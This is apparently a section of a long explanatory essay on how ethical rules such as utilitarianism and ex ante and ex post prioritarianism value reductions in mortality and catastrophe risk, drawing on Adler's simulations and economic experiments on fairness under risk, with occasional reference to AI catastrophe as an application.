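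| | Levels if all live | Levels if all die | Fall in average level | Fall in equivalent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar groups | 100 and 100 | 36 and 36 | 64 | 64 |
| Old and young | 100 and 100 | 81 and 9 | 55 | 64 |
| Rich and poor | 144 and 36 | 64 and 16 | 50 | 45 |

In the second example, the catastrophe makes an equal population very unequal, so the expected-equivalent rule gives it more weight than a utilitarian would. In the third, the catastrophe narrows an existing gap between people. This reduces the penalty for inequality from 9 to 4, so the rule gives the catastrophe less weight than a utilitarian would. The claim that a shared catastrophe gets no priority weight is therefore exactly true only if, within each outcome, everyone's whole life would be equally good.

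The implications of the competing claims view are less clear here. The young would end up far worse off than the old, but their interests don't conflict over a measure that lowers the risk for everyone. Someone who gives extra weight only to conflicting claims could therefore treat the measure as a utilitarian would, if we ignore who pays for it. The interests of young and old would conflict if we had to choose between a shelter for children and a shelter for old people. The competing claims view and the expected-equivalent rule agree when everyone's life is equally good, but they can differ when people of different ages die together.

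The rule also has the strange implication that each death in a catastrophe counts for less when more people die, because fewer people are left who are better off than the dead. Suppose everyone in a large population will have a well-being of 100, or 36 if a catastrophe kills them. Preventing the catastrophe is worth about 80 units of well-being per death if it would kill 1 percent of them, 72 if it would kill half, and 64 if it would kill everyone. Rescuing one person when everyone else will die is worth only 48 units, although she gains 64, because she would be so much better off than the others.

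One could object that a sole survivor would not have a well-being of 100. Bovens says that her well-being must include the effect of her loneliness if everyone else dies. Counting her loneliness would make her rescue worth less on every rule, including utilitarianism, but it wouldn't explain why we should also subtract something for inequality.

### Why fairer risks can mean bigger disasters

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney linked distributing risk fairly to accepting catastrophes. Fleurbaey cites him for the point that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on some people.

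An example with two people whose risks are independent shows the link. If one has a 20 percent chance of dying and the other has none, there is a 20 percent chance of one death and no chance of two. If each has a 10 percent chance instead, there is an 18 percent chance of one death and a 1 percent chance of two. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases, but spreading the risk more fairly raises the probability of two deaths from zero to 1 percent and the probability of no deaths from 80 to 81 percent.

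Suppose a government ranks policies by the expected value of a score that depends only on how many people die. If it prefers the fairer distribution, it must rank an extra 1 percent chance of two deaths plus an extra 1 percent chance of none above a 2 percent chance of one death. It must therefore prefer an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death. In that sense, a government that wants to spread risks fairly has to accept a higher chance of catastrophe.

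Ex ante prioritarians avoid this conclusion because they care who faces the risk as well as how many people die. They prefer to spread the risk, but they are indifferent between a coin toss that decides which of two people dies and one that decides whether both die, since each person has a 50% chance of dying either way. So they can favor fairness without favoring or opposing larger disasters.

Fleurbaey welcomes the preference for a shared fate. He imagines a hazard that can kill only two particular people and, if it strikes, gives each an even chance of dying. There are three cases: exactly one dies, their risks are independent, or both live or die together. Suppose the two belong to a group of ten, and each person's well-being is 100 if they live and 36 if they die. With the square root, preventing a hazard that is sure to strike raises the expected-equivalent score by 7.84 in the first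 case, 7.76 in the second and 7.68 in the third. Average expected well-being rises by 6.4 in every case.

Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard is worse if it is sure to kill someone than if there is a good chance that nobody dies. He admits that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills either everyone or nobody to one that creates independent risks. He calls the wish to avoid such catastrophes an illusion, and suggests that people feel this way because a disaster that destroys one generation may also prevent later generations from existing. His model's fixed population already includes everyone who matters, so there is no further loss.

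This is a good reason not to give the deaths of present people extra weight just because they happen together. But there is still reason to fear extinction, since the loss of future generations would have to be counted separately.

### Giving catastrophes extra weight

Adler and colleagues considered both preferences when they compared methods of valuing safety. They asked whether each method favors a fair distribution of risk and whether it is averse to catastrophe. The catastrophe-averse version of prioritarianism adds up g across people in each outcome, as ex post prioritarians do, and then applies another function, H, to the total. Like g, H always rises but gradually flattens. The score is

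Σₓ p(x) · H( Σᵢ g(wᵢ(x)) )

When H is also the square root, Raj and Sadie's policies score 4.216 if they live or die together, 4.229 if their risks are independent and 4.243 if exactly one dies. This reverses the expected-equivalent ranking. We can get the expected-equivalent rule from the same formula by using an H that becomes steeper as the total rises, and ex post prioritarianism by using a straight line.

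A summary of the comparison on the blog Healthcare Economist reports that cost-benefit analysis and the standard versions of utilitarianism and prioritarianism are not averse to catastrophe, and that only the versions that apply an additional concave function to outcomes are. It also mentions evidence that the public does not want governments to value preventing each death more highly when many people would die together.

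The catastrophe-averse rule also conflicts more sharply with people's own prospects. If everyone shares an even chance of 100 or 36, a catastrophe-averse prioritarian who uses the square root for H would give up the gamble for any certain level above about 62, while an ex post prioritarian would require more than 64. Adler points out that the catastrophe-averse rule, unlike the expected-equivalent rule, can violate ex ante Pareto even when everyone is equally well off in every outcome.

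The effect of catastrophe aversion on fairness seems worse. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of dying, but will live or die together. The catastrophe-averse prioritarian would rather kill Ann for certain and leave Bob safe, since one death is better on this rule than an even chance of two or none. It makes no difference to her whether we choose the victim by a coin toss or simply pick Ann. A defender could add a separate principle against singling people out, but it would often conflict with the rule.

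### People the choice does not affect

Utilitarianism, ex ante prioritarianism and ex post prioritarianism all let us ignore anyone whose prospects are the same under every policy. This property is called separability. The expected-equivalent and catastrophe-averse rules lack it, so under these rules even people who have already died can affect which policy is best.

Suppose Ann must choose between an even chance of a lifetime well-being of 100 or 36 and a certain 66. If we consider only her, the expected-equivalent rule favors the gamble, by 68 to 66. But the ranking can change if we include Bob, a stranger who has already died and whose lifetime well-being is fixed. If Bob's well-being was 25, the gamble still wins, by 43.25 to 43.06. If it was 100, the certain 66 wins, by 82.12 to 82. The ranking changes when Bob's level is about 65. It is hard to see why Ann's choice should depend on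 how well Bob's life went.

Adler has two objections to this. The first relies on the maxim about the informed adviser. Prioritarians rank known outcomes without regard to people who are unaffected, so an adviser who knew how things would turn out would never let Bob's level change the recommendation. The second is that the rule is hard to apply, because an analyst needs the probability of every combination of lifespans in the population, including those of people the policy doesn't affect. Assuming that people's risks are independent would make this easier, but that assumption is usually false for people who live near the same factory or use the same bridge, and it would obviously be false for an AI catastrophe.

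We could leave out the dead. Adler objects that supporters of the expected-equivalent rule need a moral reason to do this, while supporters of the other rules can do it because including the dead would not change how those rules rank the options. Leaving out the dead also makes plans inconsistent over time. Some people we count today will be dead later, and once we stop counting them, the plan that was best may no longer be best, even if everything has gone as expected.

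One could instead look for a form of the rule in which the dead make no difference. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that the only possible forms are utilitarianism and a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form can accommodate any degree of concern about inequality, but only if people's well-being stays within certain limits.

Fleurbaey replies that it is reasonable to care about inequality between generations and to avoid risks that could leave future people worse off than their ancestors. Under some versions of his rule, later generations may take any risk that improves their prospects, so long as they are sure to end up better off than earlier ones. He expects that leaving out the dead would seldom cause inconsistency in practice, because inconsistency would require a detailed plan involving later choices that affect only future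 generations. He also stresses that the rule evaluates situations, and that preventing people from taking a risk may be worse than allowing it, even if the risk creates regrettable inequality.

The first reply makes sense when we compare the living with their ancestors as groups. It helps less with Ann and Bob, because it doesn't explain why she should be more cautious if he had a better life. Fleurbaey answers that we can learn something about the final distribution even from the wellbeing of an unaffected person. If Bob is moderately well off, for example, we know that the worse-off of the two cannot end up above his level, so Ann's gains above it don't benefit whoever is worse off. But this matters only if we already care how Ann compares with Bob, and a prioritarian who follows Parfit's altitude analogy does not.

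Fleurbaey also shows that unaffected people cause trouble for rules other than his. In the following version of his example, a coin toss decides both gambles.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | Ann 50, Bob 50 | Ann 50, Bob 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Ann gambles | Ann 92, Bob 50 | Ann 10, Bob 50 | 51 and 50 |
| Both gamble | Ann 70, Bob 70 | Ann 29, Bob 29 | 49.5 and 49.5 |

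Letting Ann gamble alone seems better than no gamble, because it improves her prospects and doesn't affect Bob. No gamble seems better than having both of them gamble, because the shared gamble lowers the expected well-being of both, and they end up equal with or without it. So it should be better for Ann to gamble alone than for both to gamble. But if we rank outcomes by the sum of the square roots of each person's well-being, the shared gamble is better whichever way the coin lands, by 16.73 to 16.66 after heads and by 10.77 to 10.23 after tails.

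In general, Fleurbaey proves that we can't keep all three of these judgements unless we rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected well-being, with no special concern for the worse off. Ex ante prioritarians avoid the contradiction by rejecting dominance. Ex post prioritarians and supporters of the expected-equivalent rule avoid it by refusing Ann's gamble, but only the ex post prioritarians would refuse it whatever Bob's level of well-being was.

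Including the dead also changes what the expected-equivalent rule implies about a catastrophe. Suppose there are ten dead people for every living one, all with lifetime well-being of 16, and the living face an even chance of all getting 100 or all getting 36. Under this rule, the gamble is as good as 68 for certain for everyone alive if the dead are left out, but only as good as 64.7 if they are included, which is close to the ex post figure of 64. The catastrophe-averse figure also moves towards 64, from about 62 to 63.7. This is because, with the dead included, even a catastrophe that kills everyone alive changes the total of the square roots by only a small proportion, and over such a small range both rules are almost the same as ex post prioritarianism.

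## Simulated populations and the effects of age and income

Ex ante and ex post prioritarians can ignore correlations between people's risks, and they can ignore anyone a policy doesn't affect. This lets them value a safety measure one person at a time, using ordinary statistics on income and death rates. Adler has done this for a simulated American population. The simulation follows each person year by year because the two-outcome model that Adler and colleagues used in 2013 can't show how much age matters.

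### One more year of survival

The simulation describes each person by her age, her chance of surviving each year if she is alive at its start, and her income in each year she survives. From these, an analyst can calculate the probability of every possible lifespan and her lifetime well-being for each one. Here, the social value of risk reduction refers only to her chance of surviving the current year.

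Suppose she is now A years old. Let W(A) be her lifetime well-being if she dies this year, and W(t) her lifetime well-being if she lives for exactly t years. Let q(t) be the probability that she lives for exactly t years, given that she survives this one.

A utilitarian values each unit of risk removed at

Σₜ q(t) · W(t) − W(A)

This is the lifetime well-being she can expect if she survives the year, minus what she will have had if she doesn't. An ex post prioritarian applies g to every possible life first:

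Σₜ q(t) · g(W(t)) − g(W(A))

An ex ante prioritarian takes the utilitarian value and multiplies it by the slope of g at V, her expected lifetime well-being today:

g′(V) · [ Σₜ q(t) · W(t) − W(A) ]

V accounts for the chance that she dies this year. For most people that chance is tiny, so V is close to what she can expect if she survives.

### Twenty-five groups of Americans

Adler's population has 25 groups of equal size, with five income groups at each of five ages from 20 to 60. Income after taxes and transfers is about $22,000 a year in the lowest group, $41,000 in the middle one and $135,000 in the highest, in 2016 dollars. People earn 38 percent of these amounts before they turn 25, 131 percent in their early fifties and 67 percent from the age of 75. The middle group has the same death rates as the US population. Death rates are 50 percent higher in the lowest group and 25 percent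 lower in the highest.

Well-being in a year is the natural logarithm of income in thousands of dollars, and lifetime well-being is the sum of these values over all years. A year on $22,000 adds 3.1 and a year on $135,000 adds 4.9, so six times the income brings about 1.6 times the well-being. A year on $1,000, which is close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, adds nothing, the same as a year of being dead.

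Adler compares utilitarianism with ex post prioritarianism at priority parameters (γ) of 1 and 2. A utilitarian would approve of taking a dollar from someone in the highest group to help someone in the middle group if at least 31 cents of it arrived. For an ex post prioritarian, the minimum is 23 cents with γ = 1 and 18 cents with γ = 2. Most of the case for redistributing money therefore comes from the logarithm in the measure of well-being rather than from g.

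The next table shows the value, under each view, of the same small cut in this year's risk for different people. Each view's values are scaled so that the value for a 60-year-old in the lowest income group is 1, so they can be compared between people under one view but not between views.

| Age and income group | Utilitarian | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, lowest | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
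| 20, highest | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 40, lowest | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 40, highest | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 60, lowest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60, highest | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Adler also calculates the most a policy could cost before it did more harm than good. Each policy lowers the average risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. If only a fifth of the population is protected, their risk falls by 5 in 100,000. In the table, everyone pays the same amount, whether or not they are protected.

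| Who gets the protection | Utilitarian | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $50 | $65 | $94 |
| 20-year-olds | $72 | $118 | $223 |
| 60-year-olds | $27 | $24 | $20 |
| Lowest income group | $36 | $63 | $118 |
| Highest income group | $68 | $66 | $67 |

A payment of $50 per person equals $5 million for each death prevented, and $94 per person equals $9.4 million. If people instead pay in proportion to their income, the three amounts for protecting everyone equally rise to $73, $105 and $165.

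Prioritarians would spend more than utilitarians to protect everyone, although they often valued safety less in the earlier comparison with guaranteed help for people at 25. In that comparison, the money could have gone to people who were worse off than those it protected. Here the same people pay and benefit, and they bear the cost only if they survive, in which case they are better off than if they had died young. An ex post prioritarian therefore gives the cost less weight than the benefit.

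### Twenty-year-olds and sixty-year-olds

A utilitarian usually, but not always, prefers to protect the young because they have more years to lose. As Ferranna, Hammitt and Adler point out, the utilitarian value of protecting someone also depends on their future risks and consumption. For example, a 20-year-old who will probably die next year whatever we do gains little from surviving this year.

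Prioritarians have a further reason to favour the young. In *Fair innings?*, Adler and colleagues illustrate it with a case from Greg Bognar, in which a single dose of a drug would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. If each year adds one unit of well-being, a utilitarian is indifferent. A prioritarian who uses the square root as g values raising the younger patient's lifetime well-being from 20 to 30 at 1.01, and raising the older patient's from 70 to 80 at 0.58. Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism give the same figures because the case involves no uncertainty.

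The title refers to John Harris's idea, introduced to the public health literature in 1985, that everyone should have an equal chance to reach some reasonable age and that any years after that are a bonus. Prioritarians think a person's claim to another year weakens gradually as she gets older, so they don't need to choose a threshold age, and they also favour an 80-year-old over a 90-year-old who would gain as much.

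Adler and colleagues proved that both ex ante and ex post prioritarianism give this extra priority to the young. If a younger and an older person have the same income and the same chance of survival at each age, the ratio of the younger person's value to the older person's is always higher under either version than under utilitarianism.

But for ordinary risks, the two versions differ greatly in how much extra priority they give. We can estimate this for the middle income group from the inputs to Adler's simulation. If they die this year, a 20-year-old will have had lifetime well-being of about 55 and a 60-year-old about 204. Their expected levels are about 273 and 287, since both will probably live to old age. An ex ante prioritarian considers only these expected levels, which are nearly equal, so she has little reason to favor the young more than a utilitarian already does.

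| Value for a 20-year-old as a multiple of the value for a 60-year-old | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Ex ante | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Ex post | about 5 | more than 10 |

Even if both people had a 10 percent chance of dying this year, the ex ante multiples would rise only to about 2.9 and 3.3. The ex post version therefore gives much more support to anyone who wants to protect children and young adults from a catastrophe because they have had so little of life.

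### Past hardship and lifelong income

Under both versions of prioritarianism, past hardship strengthens a person's claim to be saved. A utilitarian ignores how well her life has gone so far, because saving her can't change that. Suppose two 50-year-olds can each expect 30 more units of well-being if they survive. One has had 50 units so far, and the other, who grew up poor, has had 30. If the prioritarian takes the square root of lifetime well-being, the ex post value of reducing the second person's risk of death is 21 percent higher than that of reducing the first person's by the same amount. The ex ante value is 15 percent higher if the risk is small.

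If two people's pasts were equally good but their futures would differ, an ex post prioritarian would favour saving the person with the better future, however fast g flattens. Adler finds this troubling but thinks we can't avoid it. Suppose Ellie and Frank each have a lifetime wellbeing of 50 so far. Both will die today without our help, and we can save only one. Ellie would go on to reach 100, and Frank would reach 80. Saving Ellie leaves one person at 100 and one at 50, while saving Frank leaves one at 80 and one at 50. As long as it doesn't matter who has which level, saving Ellie is better.

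Ex ante prioritarianism gives the same answer here because there is no uncertainty. But if Ellie and Frank each faced only a small risk of dying, and γ were 3, it would favor reducing Frank's risk. It would therefore put Frank first when the risk is small and Ellie first when death is otherwise certain, even though each of them has the same things at stake in both cases.

Usually, people who are richer in the future were also richer in the past. Suppose Ellie's well-being is k times Frank's in every year of their lives, and they have the same chances of survival. Every possible level of her lifetime well-being is then k times his. With an Atkinson function, the value of reducing her risk is

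k^(1 − γ)

times the value of reducing his, under both versions. If k is 1.5, this comes to 1.22 for the square root, 1 for the logarithm and 0.67 for γ = 2, so the richer person's survival counts for more only when γ is below 1, as in the two-outcome model. This result depends on setting the well-being of a dead person at zero, since otherwise Ellie's lifetime levels would not all be k times Frank's.

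In the simulation with γ = 1, the values are almost the same for rich and poor. The small differences arise because richer people live longer and incomes change with age. Adler's simulation doesn't include the ex ante version, but Adler and colleagues included it in a similar simulation covering the 10th to the 90th percentile of US incomes. With γ = 1, income made almost no difference under either version. With γ = 2, the value of reducing someone's risk fell as income rose, at every age and under both versions. They think γ = 1 fits the widely held view that the young should have priority in lifesaving but that income shouldn't matter. This is some reason to choose γ = 1, but no reason to choose between ex ante and ex post, because both fit that view when γ = 1.

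The measure of well-being can matter as much as γ. In another run, Adler split each group in two and made one half more cautious about gambles with money. He scaled well-being so that both halves have the same level at $1,000 and at $1 million a year, which makes the cautious half count as better off at every income in between. For a 20-year-old in the lowest income group, being cautious raises the utilitarian value from 2.8 to 6.1 but lowers the ex post value with γ = 1 from 5.3 to 4.6. It seems odd that two people with the same income and the same risks should have such different claims to protection because they feel differently about gambling. Scaling well-being differently would give different results.

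### What people would pay for safety

Government economists usually value a reduction in the risk of death by what people are willing to pay for it, and they call the result the value of a statistical life. It equals the utilitarian value of reducing a person's risk divided by the expected well-being she would get from one more dollar this year. Richer people get less well-being from an extra dollar, so they will pay more for the same protection even if their remaining life expectancy is no longer than that of poorer people.

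In the simulation, a 40-year-old in the lowest group would pay about $33 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. A 40-year-old in the highest group would pay $371 for the same reduction, 11 times as much, although its utilitarian value is less than twice as high. In *Fair innings?*, people at the 90th percentile of income generally had a value of statistical life more than 20 times that of people at the 10th percentile. The corresponding ratio was between 0.5 and 3 under utilitarianism and both kinds of prioritarianism.

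Willingness to pay can also rank the young below the middle-aged. A 20-year-old in the highest group would pay only $154 for the same protection. She has more to lose than the 40-year-old, but she doesn't earn much yet.

In Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), Adler objects that "A dollar isn't worth the same to everyone" and that protection from deadly risks shouldn't depend on what people can afford. US agencies avoid part of this problem by using one average figure for the whole population. With γ = 1, prioritarians would also treat people with different incomes alike, but not people of different ages.

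Willingness to pay is easier to defend when people pay for their own protection. A 20-year-old in the lowest group would give up about $14 of this year's income for a 1-in-100,000 reduction in her risk. A utilitarian would spend the same amount of her money on it. So would an ex ante prioritarian, because the same slope, g′(V), multiplies both the benefit and the cost and cancels out. An ex post prioritarian would spend $25 of her money with γ = 1 and $47 with γ = 2. Making her buy protection at either price would worsen her prospects by her own reckoning, an everyday violation of ex ante Pareto. The ex ante version looks more reasonable for setting what she and others like her should pay for their own safety. The case against willingness to pay is much stronger when other people bear the costs, as when the rich pay to protect the poor.

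### From ordinary risks to catastrophes

These results are for very small changes in ordinary risks, and some of them don't carry over to catastrophes. If a measure lowered everyone's risk by one percentage point, the reduction would be 1,000 times as large as in the simulation. For a utilitarian or an ex post prioritarian, the benefit would also be 1,000 times as large, but the acceptable cost would not. Multiplying the utilitarian's $50 by 1,000 gives $50,000 per person, which is more than a year's income for three of the five groups. Well-being falls faster and faster as income runs out, so the acceptable cost in a single year would be much lower.

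The simulation also assumes that one person's death leaves everyone else's income and chances of survival unchanged. Adler explains how to relax this assumption for a man whose health depends on whether his friend is alive. The analyst treats the two men as a group, assigns probabilities to their joint outcomes, and uses these to work out each man's prospects. In a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity, almost everyone's life would depend on who else survived, so the group would be the whole population. The analyst could still use the formulas for each person, but she could no longer take the inputs from tables of ordinary death rates and incomes.

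In the simulation, death is also the only harm that can cut a person's future short. An AI catastrophe might instead leave people alive but permanently poor or disabled. Adler's method can include these outcomes if the analyst provides probabilities for a person's health and income in each future year. It also allows for years that are worse than being dead. Nobody has past data to estimate such probabilities for AI.

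The simulation includes only Americans, and even the lowest income group has about $60 a day. Adding the world's poorest people would cause problems at the bottom of the well-being scale. A woman who lives on $1,000 a year throughout her life has zero lifetime well-being however long she lives, so a utilitarian would place no value on extending her life by another such year. For a prioritarian using an Atkinson function, the first small gain to her could outweigh almost anything else, because the slope of g at zero is infinite. Comparing AI safety with help for the very poor would therefore require a different zero.

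The population is fixed as well, so the simulation leaves out future generations, as the basic formulas do.

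## Experiments on how people judge unequal risks

Philosophers defend ex ante or ex post prioritarianism partly by appealing to intuitions about imaginary patients, siblings and coin tosses. Economists have run experiments on similar choices, usually asking people to divide small sums of money or chances of winning them. *How noise shapes social choice* (Hoechtl, 2024) cites five earlier studies in which people often gave everyone an equal chance of winning rather than making one person certain to win. An ex ante prioritarian also prefers equal chances here, while an ex post prioritarian is indifferent, as with Diamond's coin toss.

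### Sharing money and sharing chances

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, recruited 152 students at the University of Maryland and made half of them givers. Each giver had 100 tokens, worth $10 in total, and decided how many to give to an anonymous partner. They made this decision under several rules, and a computer picked one decision to pay out. The table shows what a gift of x tokens did under five of the rules. In the first three rows, the giver kept the remaining tokens as money.

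| Effect of giving x tokens | Average gift | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gets x for certain | 21 | 50% |
| Partner has an x percent chance of 100 | 16 | 49% |
| Partner has a 2x percent chance of 50 | 15 | 39% |
| Partner has an x percent chance of a single prize of 100, and otherwise the giver wins it | 18 | 57% |
| As above, but with a separate prize and a separate draw for each person | 16 | 54% |

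Under the fourth rule, one person always ends up with the whole prize and the other with nothing. A giver who judges only final results, and who cares even slightly more about her own winnings than the other person's, should therefore keep every token. Yet 33 of the 76 givers shared their chances, giving away 42 tokens on average, so they must have cared about chances as well as results.

Givers gave about a quarter less when the partner got a chance of 100 instead of money for certain. If they had cared only about expected amounts, they would have given the same under every rule, since on average giving x tokens always cost them x and brought the partner x. Brock and colleagues concluded that people probably care about both chances and results.

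In *Dictating the Risk*, a comment on the experiment, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) called the evidence against a pure concern for chances weak at best. They pointed out that the most relevant comparisons showed no significant differences, and that the argument relies on the assumption that people are risk-neutral. The second objection matters for prioritarians because they apply g to well-being, not money. If a certain $5 is better for the partner than an even chance of $10, replacing the certain $5 with the gamble lowers the partner's expected well-being, so even a purely ex ante prioritarian has a reason to change her gift. Freundt and Lange (2017) note that models of fairness under risk usually rely on the same assumption.

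Later experiments tried to separate fairness from attitudes to risk. Cettolin and co-authors found that people's own risk preferences predicted how much they gave, and that existing models of ex ante and ex post fairness had only limited support. *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Feldman and López Vargas, 2023) presents a model that separates the two and tests it with four kinds of choice. Most subjects tried to make chances fair, and most also took more or less risk depending on how unequal the results might be. There is fairly good evidence, then, that many people care about both fair chances and unequal results, but much less agreement about how they combine the two.

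Chance may also give people an excuse to give less. In the Maryland experiment, a partner who won nothing could not tell whether the giver had been mean or the draw unlucky. Brock and colleagues accept that some givers may have kept more for this reason, a motive unrelated to either version of prioritarianism.

### Changing one's mind after the draw

People's views about fairness are easier to see when they have no money of their own at stake. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, asked 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego, to divide lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, one of which would win a real $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten of the 20 tickets, often unequally, and each subject assigned the other ten.

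When the computer gave all of its tickets to family A, most subjects gave all or nearly all of theirs to family B, so each family had about an even chance. In the main sessions, subjects later learned whether the winning ticket was among the ten they had assigned, though not which ticket it was, and could reassign those ten. If it was among them and B held all ten, B was certain to win unless the subject moved some. Many subjects moved five tickets to A, which made the chances equal again.

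In 44 percent of the pairs of choices in these sessions, subjects equalised the overall chances and then split the remaining tickets equally. In another 17 percent, they equalised the overall chances but left their tickets where they were after hearing the news.

Ex post prioritarianism doesn't recommend the equal split after the news, although Andreoni and colleagues call that split "ex post fair". Exactly one family gets $10 however the tickets are divided, so an ex post prioritarian who regards the families as equally badly off is indifferent between the divisions both before and after the news. The switch is more like the behavior of an ex ante prioritarian who reapplies her formula whenever she learns something, as in Gustafsson's example of Alice and Bob.

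But before the draw, that ex ante prioritarian should want to stop herself from switching. If she does switch, family A wins whenever the computer's tickets win and half the time when hers do, so its overall chance is 75 percent. To see whether people would want to prevent this, Andreoni and colleagues asked 46 other subjects to say in advance what should happen if the winning ticket was one of theirs. Subjects split the ten tickets equally in 57 percent of these plans and kept the overall chances equal in only 16 percent.

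Another 72 subjects made choices that they could revise, and could later give up the option to revise. Those who had switched to an equal split both times kept the option in more than half of their later choices and gave it up in 17 percent. Subjects who had never revised were the most willing to give it up, perhaps because they didn't want to enter the same answer twice.

Andreoni and colleagues infer that most people follow a simple rule: treat the families equally each time they choose. Several subjects wrote afterwards that they had used the same reasoning both times, and none mentioned the conflict.

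The most common judgement in this experiment therefore fits neither formula. Its popularity gives it little support, because someone who wants to give two families equal chances but adopts a plan that gives one of them a 75 percent chance has failed to do what she intended. One could reply that the duty to treat people equally applies to each choice separately, regardless of the overall chances. The experiment does not show whether subjects believed this or hadn't worked out the overall chances.

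### How much a $10 prize can tell us

In another version, 72 subjects could make the prize larger by moving all ten of their tickets to the family they had favoured less. For someone who had equalised the chances, this would have meant giving one family at least an 85 percent chance. Subjects refused an extra 10 cents three-quarters of the time and an extra $5 nearly half the time.

Prioritarianism can't explain such a strong preference. Suppose each family has lifetime well-being of 25 and the prize adds one unit, which is surely more than $10 would add. Let g be the square root. An ex ante prioritarian prefers giving each family an even chance to giving one of them certain victory, but she would change her mind if the certain winner's prize grew by about five cents. Over such a small range, g is almost a straight line, so she is nearly a utilitarian. Subjects who turned down $5 were probably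 applying a norm about how to share a windfall, without considering how well the families' lives would go as a whole.

The experiments are therefore better at showing that people value equal chances than at showing how much priority they give to the worse off, and we can't use them to choose a value for γ. In a more direct test, people would choose for two strangers between equal lives and a gamble like Lillian and Maya's. Neither the Maryland nor the San Diego experiment offered this choice, and no laboratory could offer it with real lives.

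Governments sometimes hold lotteries with much higher stakes. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, a paper on what equity means in economics, lists the Vietnam draft lottery, random tax audits and calls for jury service as American practices that treat people equally beforehand but not afterwards. Manski thinks democracies usually want equal treatment afterwards too. For example, people with the same income, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal income tax. The draft lottery shows that people may accept equal chances even when lives are at stake, but it is weak evidence for ex ante prioritarianism, because an ex post prioritarian can also accept the lottery as a way of choosing between equally good outcomes.

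### Bad luck and bad choices

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied what people consider fair after a risk has turned out well for some and badly for others. Participants chose between safe and risky options, and the experiment allowed redistribution once the results were known. Many considered only whether people had had the same opportunities, but most wanted some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished inequalities due to luck from those due to different choices. These findings held for both people with money at stake and impartial spectators.

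Neither prioritarian formula distinguishes luck from choice. Two people who end up at 36 have the same claim, even if one chose a dangerous gamble and the other had it imposed on them. A prioritarian could add a principle about responsibility, and the experiment suggests that many people would want one. Such a principle would probably favour most potential victims of an AI catastrophe, because they have little say in whether anyone takes the risk.

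People also seem to care whether a loss comes from chance or from another person. In *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,152 participants in which either chance or someone else's action decided how a risky investment turned out. Participants accepted less inequality, and redistributed much more, when the result depended on another person. Some participants, whom the researchers call "Insurers", always compensated people who had taken a risk and lost.

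The participants were compensating people for losses that had already happened, so these results don't support spending more on prevention. Someone might think that a company owes a great deal to the people it harms and still give no more weight to preventing harm by companies than to preventing harm by earthquakes.

### Taking risks for somebody else

The single-patient case depends on whether a stranger should be more cautious on the patient's behalf than she would be herself. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) tested whether people are in fact more cautious for others. In the usual experiment, participants choose between lotteries for another person at no cost to themselves, so a selfish participant has no reason to think about the answer. In this experiment, participants could be generous only at a cost to themselves.

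The experimenters first found a guaranteed sum and a lottery that a participant considered equally good for herself. They then scaled both by the same factor and offered her choices between money for herself and either the sum or the lottery for someone else. If she would give up more of her own money to provide the sum than to provide the lottery, she is more cautious for the other person than for herself. This was the most common pattern, although a considerable share of participants were selfish.

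Earlier studies had conflicting results. Agranov and colleagues cite one in which Indian management students took more risk for others than for themselves, and another in which people took less risk when choosing for a group. Their own method gave more consistent answers across tasks and better predicted choices they had left out of the analysis, which is a good reason to give it more weight.

An ex post prioritarian would expect this extra caution, because she applies g on top of whatever caution a person already has about money. But the participants may not have known how much risk the other person would like, or may have thought it wrong to gamble with someone else's money, and neither reason requires giving priority to the worse off. The result makes the ex post verdict about the patient seem less odd, but it doesn't show that a stranger should override a patient who wants to take the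 gamble.

### One large accident or many small ones

Keeney's argument that fairer risks can mean bigger disasters led to an early survey, reported in the same journal in a note also called *Equity and Public Risk*. The survey compared the certain death of one person, not yet identified, with independent risks that would kill one person on average. In a population of 1,000, each person would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Independent risks would give about a 37 percent chance of no deaths, a 37 percent chance of one death and a 26 percent chance of two or more.

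Most respondents preferred the one certain death to the independent risks, which is the catastrophe-averse choice in this comparison. Only the catastrophe-averse rule gives the same ranking. Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism rank the two options equally if everyone is equally likely to be the victim, and the expected-equivalent rule ranks the independent risks higher.

Later research, however, has mostly found evidence against an aversion to catastrophes. Many government agencies give extra weight to accidents that could kill many people, on the assumption that the public wants this. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) asked people to choose between policies and found no support for that assumption. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review by Rheinberger and Treich of studies from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision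 sciences, defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for less spread in the number of deaths when the average stays the same. It finds more evidence against this preference than for it.

Surveys of how frightening people find a hazard measure something different from surveys of which policies they would choose. Rare disasters do frighten people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, even though driving is more dangerous. But a person can dread plane crashes without thinking that the government should spend more to prevent a death in a crash than a death on the road.

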